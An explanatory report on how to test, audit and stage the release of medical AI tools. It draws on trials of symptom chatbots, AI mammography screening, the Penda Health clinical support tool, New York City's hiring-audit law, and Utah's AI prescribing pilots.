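A test of Example A's chatbot should include people like its users. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2024 with 1,298 British adults, though the illnesses were invented. They published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

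Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed unanimously on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

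The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each group provided 600 responses, with no more than two from any person. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each.

| Share of responses | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
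|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it succeeded a little under half the time. About 43% of all participants chose the best course of action, with no significant difference between the chatbot users and the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

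#### Where communication failed

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they were given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out important information, and the participant later mentioned more symptoms in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss.

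The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a chatbot recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain.

The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

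Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores across scenarios showed no relationship to the real participants' scores.

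The experiment has two important limits. Participants were reading about symptoms that they didn't have, and someone with a terrible headache might describe it better or make a worse decision. GPT-4o is also several generations behind OpenAI's current models, and newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores when models are tested without users will lead to better results for the people who use them.

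A hospital could afford to repeat the experiment with its own chatbot. Participants received £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, although the doctors' time and the software would have added to the cost.

#### Newer models

Chatbots that interview their users seem to reduce the problem of missing information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28% more accurate. An answer counted as accurate if the correct diagnosis was among the top five.

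The study treated the diagnosis that users said a clinician had given them as correct, and only 1,228 users reported one. The chatbots also produced better lists of possible diagnoses than clinicians who read the same conversations, but those clinicians couldn't ask questions of their own. Every user had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one, and the accuracy figures cover the chatbots' diagnoses, not what users decided to do.

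*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) has a similar gap. Google offered 5,960 American adults either a basic chatbot or one of two designed to prepare them for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the specialised chatbots as more comprehensive, and people who used those chatbots more often said in a survey that they felt prepared. Medical safety was similarly high in all three groups. Participants answered the survey immediately after the conversation, so it couldn't measure whether the appointment went better.

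More capable models don't remove the gap between how well a tool performs and how well its users perform. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study had access to GPT-5.4 but left out many of its good recommendations. For members of the public, we lack a study comparing how often people choose the right level of care with and without a current chatbot.

### Mammography in Sweden

The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening is among the strongest evidence that an AI tool can help in routine care. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the software assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them detect suspicious areas.

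The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit fell just inside the 20% non-inferiority margin that the researchers had set beforehand, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than that margin. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also reports that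 an earlier analysis found a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The published rates imply that the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have caused symptoms after the two years. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Longer follow-up could help distinguish the two.

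The chatbot experiment and MASAI differed in ways that may explain their results. In MASAI, the software received mammograms directly, so nobody had to decide which symptoms to mention. Trained radiologists, not patients, interpreted the output. The software also changed how the clinic divided its work, so part of the benefit didn't depend on anyone accepting its suggestions.

### Fewer errors but no clear gain for patients

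The Penda Health studies tested a language model on a much broader task. For the 2025 study, Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use AI Consult. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits, and independent physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits.

In the main study period, the physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. However, the physicians' agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only modestly better than chance. They could also judge only what was in the notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so part of the improvement may have been in record-keeping rather than care.

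In follow-up calls, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a gap that chance could easily explain. Many illnesses seen in primary care get better even after imperfect treatment, which makes a difference between the groups hard to detect.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Patients given inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate medicine (12.3%), possibly because some wanted an antibiotic they didn't need. Clinicians' opinions are no substitute for outcomes either. Every clinician in the AI group who answered a survey said the tool improved care, but 37% of the group didn't answer. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

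#### The 2026 trial

A later trial at Penda used patient outcomes as its main measure and was published in June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that they randomised 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts reviewed cases to decide whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

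Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other, so it matters that the analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

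Experts again preferred the AI group's notes, and the odds that they rated the recorded treatment plan as appropriate were 71% higher for that group. This does not prove that patients recovered better, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on patients. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

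A developer selling AI Consult could fairly claim that it improves clinicians' recorded decisions in clinics like Penda's. A hospital that wanted fewer treatment failures would still need evidence that the tool reduces them.

### Does a human check work?

Developers often answer doubts about a tool by promising that a human checks every output. Suppose a nurse reviews the advice from Example A's chatbot before the user sees it. The version with 95% sensitivity misses 100 emergencies a year. If the nurse catches 90% of these, 10 are still missed, but if she catches 30%, 70 are. The safety of the whole service therefore depends on what share she catches, which nobody has measured.

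These errors are hard to catch because they are rare. The chatbot would give less urgent advice to 88,300 users a year, so the nurse would see one missed emergency in about 880 checks. At two minutes each, all 88,300 checks would take over 2,900 hours, and anyone short of time would be tempted to skim.

#### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when one should have rejected it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this by asking 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%.

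A nurse who has seen the chatbot's advice is not an independent check on it. One remedy is to have her record her own judgement before she sees the advice, although this loses much of the time the chatbot saves.

#### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue has the opposite effect, as people start to ignore alarms after hearing many of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional one in the same visit. Only about 16% of the chatbot's emergency alerts would be correct, so a nurse who reviewed them would have good reason to become sceptical.

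Clinicians can also disregard warnings that are usually right. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review AI Consult's advice in 1,000 cases with red alerts. The experts rated 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases.

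Training and design can change how often clinicians resolve an AI tool's alerts. At the start of Penda's 2025 rollout, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both in the group that could see the alerts and in the group that couldn't. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to about 20% in the group that saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other. A hospital that buys the same software without the coaching shouldn't expect the same results. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been chance.

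The number of unresolved alerts is an imperfect measure because AI Consult itself determines when an alert is resolved, and clinicians might learn to write whatever clears the alert. The physicians' ratings are a useful check, and the physicians did find more errors in visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis or treatment.

#### Loss of skill

Someone who relies on a tool for months may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for some patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of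 the fall.

Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from their tool. The share of visits in which the tool's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but didn't fall in the other group. The AI group still had the tool, so this doesn't show how they would do without it. A hospital could find out by switching the tool off for a random sample of sessions and comparing the results with those from before its introduction. A single afternoon's test would not be enough, because people's responses change with experience. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that address this problem.

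#### Inserting known errors

The most direct way to test a human check is to insert known errors and count how many the checker catches. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener notices.

For Example A, the hospital could write messages from invented users with emergencies, attach advice that is not urgent enough and mix them into the nurse's normal work. If she caught the error in all 59 independent cases, the hospital could rule out a miss rate of 5% or more for errors of that kind. The hospital would need to test several nurses, at night as well as during the day, since one nurse's results are weak evidence of how her colleagues would perform.

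The inserted errors should be rare and about as subtle as the chatbot's real ones, preferably copied from them. A nurse who sees an error in one of every ten cases will stay alert, and her score will overstate how well she does when the rate is one in 880. Even at one in 200, inserting 59 errors would take 11,800 cases, so the hospital may have to accept a higher rate and treat the result as optimistic.

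The hospital also needs to count how often the nurse rejects correct advice. Otherwise, she could get a perfect score by sending everyone to the emergency department. Some cases should appear without the chatbot's advice, to show whether she does better alone. If the errors involve real patients' records, as they might in a test of software that drafts clinical notes, the system must remove every error before it can affect care, including those the checker approved.

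An exam board can test its examiners in the same way, by attaching wrong marks to scripts whose correct marks it has already agreed.

### What researchers have to disclose

A hospital can judge these studies only if their authors report enough detail. Researchers have written reporting guidelines for the different kinds of study, each with a checklist:

| Kind of study | Main guidelines | Examples of what authors should disclose |
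|---|---|---|
| Past records and silent trials | TRIPOD+AI for prediction models, STARD-AI for diagnostic tests | Where the data came from, whom the study left out, how the researchers established the correct answer |
| Written cases and simulated patients | CHART for chatbots that give health advice, TRIPOD-LLM for language models in medicine | The exact model, the prompts, how the researchers marked the answers |
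| Early supervised use | DECIDE-AI | Users' training and experience, how often they followed the advice, malfunctions, changes to the tool during the study |
| Randomised trials | CONSORT-AI for results, SPIRIT-AI for the plan | The version, how staff handled poor or missing inputs, how the output affected decisions, an analysis of the tool's errors |

The guidelines have no legal force of their own and are influential mainly because some journals require authors to submit a completed checklist. They cover how a study is reported, not how it is designed, so a researcher can follow one perfectly while describing a weak study.

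Disclosure still makes weaknesses easier to find. Agweyu and colleagues report using the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and give its settings. They also disclose that a configuration error temporarily gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult, which accounted for 45 recorded violations. Readers can therefore see that the error was too small to explain the result. Half the trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues found omit the model version, which should be reported under CONSORT-AI.

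## Independent audits and the access they need

Reporting guidelines depend on researchers completing the checklists honestly. In an audit, someone else checks a tool or its operator against stated criteria and is able to report failure.

The developer of Example A's chatbot can test it more thoroughly than anyone else because it has the model, the logs and the staff who built them, but it loses money if the chatbot fails those tests. Some companies have internal audit teams separate from their product teams, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues consider them too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). A hospital can run its own check, such as a silent trial, on its own patients, but it can't see tests the developer chose not to disclose. An independent auditor has no stake in the result and can examine the developer's records as well as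 the product. One such audit can serve many hospitals, though each still needs a local test, given how much the Epic sepsis model's performance varied between sites.

### Auditing a process or a product

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records through which an organisation controls its AI. To earn a certificate, an organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibility for them, monitor them and correct faults. An outside certification body examines records and interviews staff to check this. The standard doesn't set any minimum performance figures, such as a required sensitivity for a symptom checker.

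A firm can therefore pass with an unsafe product. Suppose the chatbot's developer has a written policy of releasing any version with a sensitivity of at least 80%. The team measures 82%, a manager signs the form, and staff log every complaint and review the log each quarter. The certifier finds that the firm has followed its procedures and issues the certificate. At that sensitivity, the chatbot would miss 360 of Example A's 2,000 emergencies in a year. A good certifier might question the 80%, but the standard gives no figure to compare it with.

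Auditing the process is still useful, because a product audit covers only one version and the hospital also wants to know whether the firm will test the next one properly. But buyers need to know which kind of audit they are looking at. URAC, an American accreditor, gave its first health care AI accreditations to three companies in August. Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, describes the standards behind them as governance standards.

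### A product audit, step by step

| Step | Access the auditor needs | In Example A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scope and version | The exact claim, the version log and the live product | Version 4.2, for adults typing their own symptoms in English |
| 2. Obtain the claim and raw results | Every test the developer ran, case by case, including excluded cases | Each conversation, the advice given and the correct urgency |
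| 3. Recompute the headline figures | The test plan and the rules for exclusions | Sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals |
| 4. Test on unseen cases | Enough use of the product, on patients' settings, without the developer watching | New emergencies and non-emergencies |
| 5. Check subgroups and serious errors | Users' characteristics, and clinicians to read the errors | Results by fluency in English, and a review of every missed emergency |
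| 6. Inspect complaints and incidents | Complaint logs, incident reports and staff interviews | Reports of delayed treatment, from the developer and from hospitals |
| 7. Report the findings | A contractual right to publish | A statement of which parts of the claim hold |
| 8. Verify repairs | The repaired version and more unseen cases | A full retest of version 4.3 |

In an invented example, the developer advertises a sensitivity of 96% because the chatbot caught 384 of 400 emergencies. The raw results contain 420 emergencies, because the developer left out 20 conversations in which the connection failed before the chatbot gave any advice. The auditor counts these as misses, since someone with chest pain whose chat breaks off has received no warning. The sensitivity falls to 91%, below the 95% in the claim.

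On 300 new emergencies, the chatbot catches 273, again 91%. It catches 227 of 240 (95%) among people fluent in English but only 46 of 60 (77%) among everyone else. Clinicians read the 27 missed cases and find that eight are strokes that users described in everyday words. The complaint log contains four reports of delayed stroke treatment, and the developer had closed each one as an isolated case.

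The developer may correct factual errors in the draft report but not its conclusions. It will also want to see the missed cases so that it can fix the fault. The auditor should share only some of them and write new stroke descriptions for the retest, since the developer may have fixed only the phrases it was shown. The retest must also include people without emergencies, because the easiest fix is to send far more users to hospital.

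A developer could also give the auditor a better version than the one patients use. Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical "signatures", which compare patterns in the two versions' output. As a simpler precaution, the auditor could open an ordinary customer account and ask both versions the same questions.

If a developer withholds records without a good reason, the auditor should assume that the records are unfavourable, as Brundage and colleagues recommend by analogy with financial auditing. But a developer that built its chatbot on another company's model probably doesn't have the training data, and the audit report should then list the checks that the auditor couldn't make.

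Procedures like this one are still new. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a broader framework on a public agency's tool for allocating resources and interviewed six experts about it. The framework revealed problems specific to that tool, but the researchers describe their evidence as early.

### Levels of assurance

How much an audit can find depends on how much the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper for the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, announced in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies that build the most capable models:

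| Level | Typical length | Main access | What it could still miss | When feasible (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the system's internals, test logs, incident records and staff | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, or sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
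| 3, high | Years | Full access to models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of hardware and premises by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The forecasts for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. The levels are a proposal without legal force. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of such models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

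A level describes how confident the auditor is in their conclusion, not how safe the product is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so "level 2" doesn't tell a hospital that a product is safe. A level 1 auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, and so would not find the 20 missing conversations in Example A. A level 2 auditor would find them, because that level of audit can detect when a company has picked its most favourable results.

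### Private test sets

The fourth step fails if the developer has already seen the cases. To build a private test set for Example A, an auditor could collect recent symptom descriptions from clinics that have never supplied the developer with data, remove identifying details, and have clinicians write extra cases for rare emergencies. At least two other clinicians should independently judge how urgent each case is, and the auditor should drop any case they can't agree on. For Example B, the equivalent is a set of new exam scripts that several examiners have marked separately.

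Keeping the test cases secret is difficult because most chatbots run on the developer's servers, so the developer receives every question the auditor asks. The contract can forbid the developer to store or read the questions. Running the model in a sealed computing environment gives stronger protection, because the developer can't see the questions and the auditor can't copy the model. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. In July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data in a sealed environment, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it can't yet help a hospital choose a symptom checker.

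Scores can also reveal information about the test questions. If a developer can submit 50 versions of a system and see each one's score, it can keep the version that happens to suit those questions. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts.

Auditors need to refresh even a well-guarded test set, for example by replacing a third of the cases each year. If a chatbot catches 99% of the old emergencies and 90% of the new ones, the old cases may have leaked or the new ones may be harder. To help tell which, the auditor can run a version of the chatbot from before the old cases were first used. If that version does equally well on the old and new cases, a leak is more likely.

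When an auditor keeps its test cases secret, outsiders can't find the faulty ones. The auditor can reduce this problem by publishing cases after retiring them, much as exam boards publish past papers, and by letting a second group of experts inspect the current set in confidence.

### Who pays, who chooses and who answers for mistakes

The company under audit often pays the auditor. Making the fee independent of the result is necessary but not enough, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they wanted to see progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. Hospitals considering Example A's chatbot could pay into a common fund, and a body that no developer controls could assign the auditor.

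Other professions limit the share of a firm's annual fees that may come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be hard to apply to auditors of leading AI companies because there are so few clients. It is easier to require that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and wait before taking a job there. Accreditation helps if the accrediting body can bar a bad auditor. The United States created such an overseer for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, and Brundage and colleagues want one for AI.

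AVERI has its own interests to disclose. Its funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company.

Auditors' liability is harder to settle. If an auditor approves a chatbot that then misses a stroke, the patient has no contract with the auditor, and the auditor's contract with the developer may cap damages. An auditor who risks nothing can be lenient, but few firms would audit a medical chatbot if one mistake could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

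The parties should agree on what will be published before testing begins. Otherwise, a developer can commission three audits and publish only the most favorable one. A public summary can give the version, methods, main results and unrepaired faults, while the hospital and any regulator receive the full report.

### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Most of the audit procedure doesn't require access to trade secrets, which developers object that auditors could leak. Auditors can test new cases with ordinary access to the product and recompute a score from the model's answers alone. When they do need confidential material, they can read it on the company's premises under a nondisclosure agreement, as financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies already do. The objection is stronger for training data, which auditors would need in order to check directly whether the model had been trained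 on the test cases.

Privacy matters most when the auditor inspects complaints, because complaints describe people's illnesses. Removing names may not protect someone who mentions a rare disease and a small town. The auditor can work inside the hospital's own system and take away only counts and examples carefully edited to remove identifying details.

Cost is the most serious of the three objections. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Auditing one chatbot should cost less than auditing a company that builds frontier models. Even if it cost $300,000, ten hospitals the size of Example A's splitting the bill would pay 30 cents per user in the first year. A start-up with one customer can't split the cost that way, but exempting it would leave that customer's patients without the protection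 of an audit. Shared test sets would lower the price for everyone.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required bias audits of some AI hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that rely heavily on such software to choose candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But the city's law sets no pass mark, so a low ratio doesn't by itself stop an employer from using the tool.

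Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining employers had broken the law, used no such software, or decided that their software had too little influence on hiring to count. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps partly because employers with worse results kept them private.

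The published audits were often weak. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 of them. Some used invented applicants, in at least one case with scores from a random-number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, so an employer could rely on an audit with little or no data from its own hiring.

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the result. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. If it also rejects 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them are women, it has advanced 45 of 120 women and the ratio falls to 0.75. Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8, but the share was 28% under the milder assumption that applicants with missing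 data resembled the others.

The law also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Employers usually lease the software, so neither they nor their auditors can easily see the vendor's data.

Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025, the state comptroller published a review of the responsible city department's first two years of enforcement. The department had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

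The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that the department now has more money and staff and enforces more aggressively, including on algorithmic decisions. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

A health or education regulator that requires audits can avoid several of these faults by deciding for itself which tools the duty covers, setting a pass mark and insisting on data from the setting where people will use the tool. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public collection of audits, with version numbers, where employers can't overwrite old results. Some employers had posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one.

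### The dispute over health AI laboratories

In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test medical AI before hospitals bought it. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 laboratories and promised two by the end of 2024. In October 2024, members were still asking who would pay for the tests and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

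Four Republican members of Congress warned that the laboratories would "lead to regulatory capture and stifle innovation", Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* reports. Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of its own regulation. Large technology companies belonged to CHAI, and a laboratory at a leading hospital might have judged products that competed with the hospital's own. In October 2025, after CHAI had dropped the plan, the deputy health secretary and the head of the FDA similarly objected in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that the government had left regulation to "the companies that profit from it". Anderson replied that CHAI's 3,000 members include start-ups and smaller providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won’t Squeeze Out The Startups*.

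A broad membership doesn't remove the conflict of interest. According to one start-up, some firms share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, which is a poor arrangement for an organisation that recommends partners to hospitals. But the critics are arguing about who should control the testing, and they don't offer hospitals another way to get tools tested.

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed in early 2025 for a different reason. Hospitals were more interested in monitoring the tools they already used than in testing tools before buying them. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI turned to partnerships with companies that sell monitoring and management software, and in February 2026 it asked those companies to stop calling themselves certified by CHAI.

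Smaller projects have continued parts of the idea. BeeKeeper AI, one of CHAI's partners, uses a secure system to test different companies' heart-failure models on records from two medical schools. The American Heart Association is working on a laboratory for AI that predicts heart disease. CHAI launched an initiative in July 2026 to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). In a December interview with Hughes, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (2026), Anderson still described proving that the tools work as the industry's biggest obstacle.

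## Releasing in stages, monitoring and controlling changes

A tool that passes its tests and audits may still have undiscovered faults. Staged release limits the harm those faults can do. At first, a clinician approves every output before it reaches a patient. Later, clinicians review outputs after patients receive them, and eventually they review only a sample. Each stage should also produce evidence for deciding whether to move to the next.

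### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying staged release with AI that prescribes medicines. The state's regulatory "sandbox" lets officials suspend certain rules so that a company can test a new technology. In a one-year pilot that ends in October 2027, Nolla Health's app prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments to adults who haven't seen a doctor. It can choose only from pre-approved treatments, and it doesn't cover severe acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. The last column of the table applies the 3 ÷ *n* rule to a record with no errors.

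| Stage | What a physician does | Error rate that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews every prescription afterwards, daily | 0.6% |
| After that | Reviews a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

The table counts the first 100 patients among the 500. If the second stage covers 500 more, the 0.6% becomes 0.5%.

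An error-free record is unlikely if "error" means any disagreement with a physician. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If they disagreed with 4%, there would be about four disagreements in the first 100 patients, and the chance of having none would be under 2%. The physicians therefore need to decide in advance which disagreements are serious. A missed skin cancer could be serious, unlike a preference for a different cream.

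Only a few patients are at risk of serious errors of that kind. If Example A's hospital copied Nolla's numbers, about two of its first 100 users and ten of its first 500 would have emergencies. Even if the chatbot caught all ten, the hospital could rule out only a miss rate above 26%. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, it would have to keep reviewing every case until about 2,950 people had used the chatbot. The number of users is a poor basis for moving to the next stage unless the hospital knows how many of them could have revealed the fault.

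#### The earlier pilot

Utah's first prescribing pilot, which began in January 2026, lets an AI service called Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 afterwards. They then review 5–10% each month.

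With a sample that small, physicians can easily miss a fault. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals in a month, ten of them are dangerous, and physicians review a sample of 50. There is a 60% chance that the sample includes none of the dangerous ones.

The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase, including the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of them. A high rate of agreement with physicians can also be misleading. If physicians would approve 97% of requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time. The document guards against this by requiring separate agreement rates for approvals and refusals.

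Doctronic has reported 97% agreement and no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the company received 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI and the case raised a safety concern. That is about 2% if reviewers examined 600 renewals, and more if they examined fewer. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state's website cites Doctronic's own case analyses, which rate the reported incidents between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

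The claim of no adverse events is weak evidence because the company has to report only harm it knows about. A patient whose kidneys deteriorate on a renewed drug may never suspect the drug, or may tell a different doctor.

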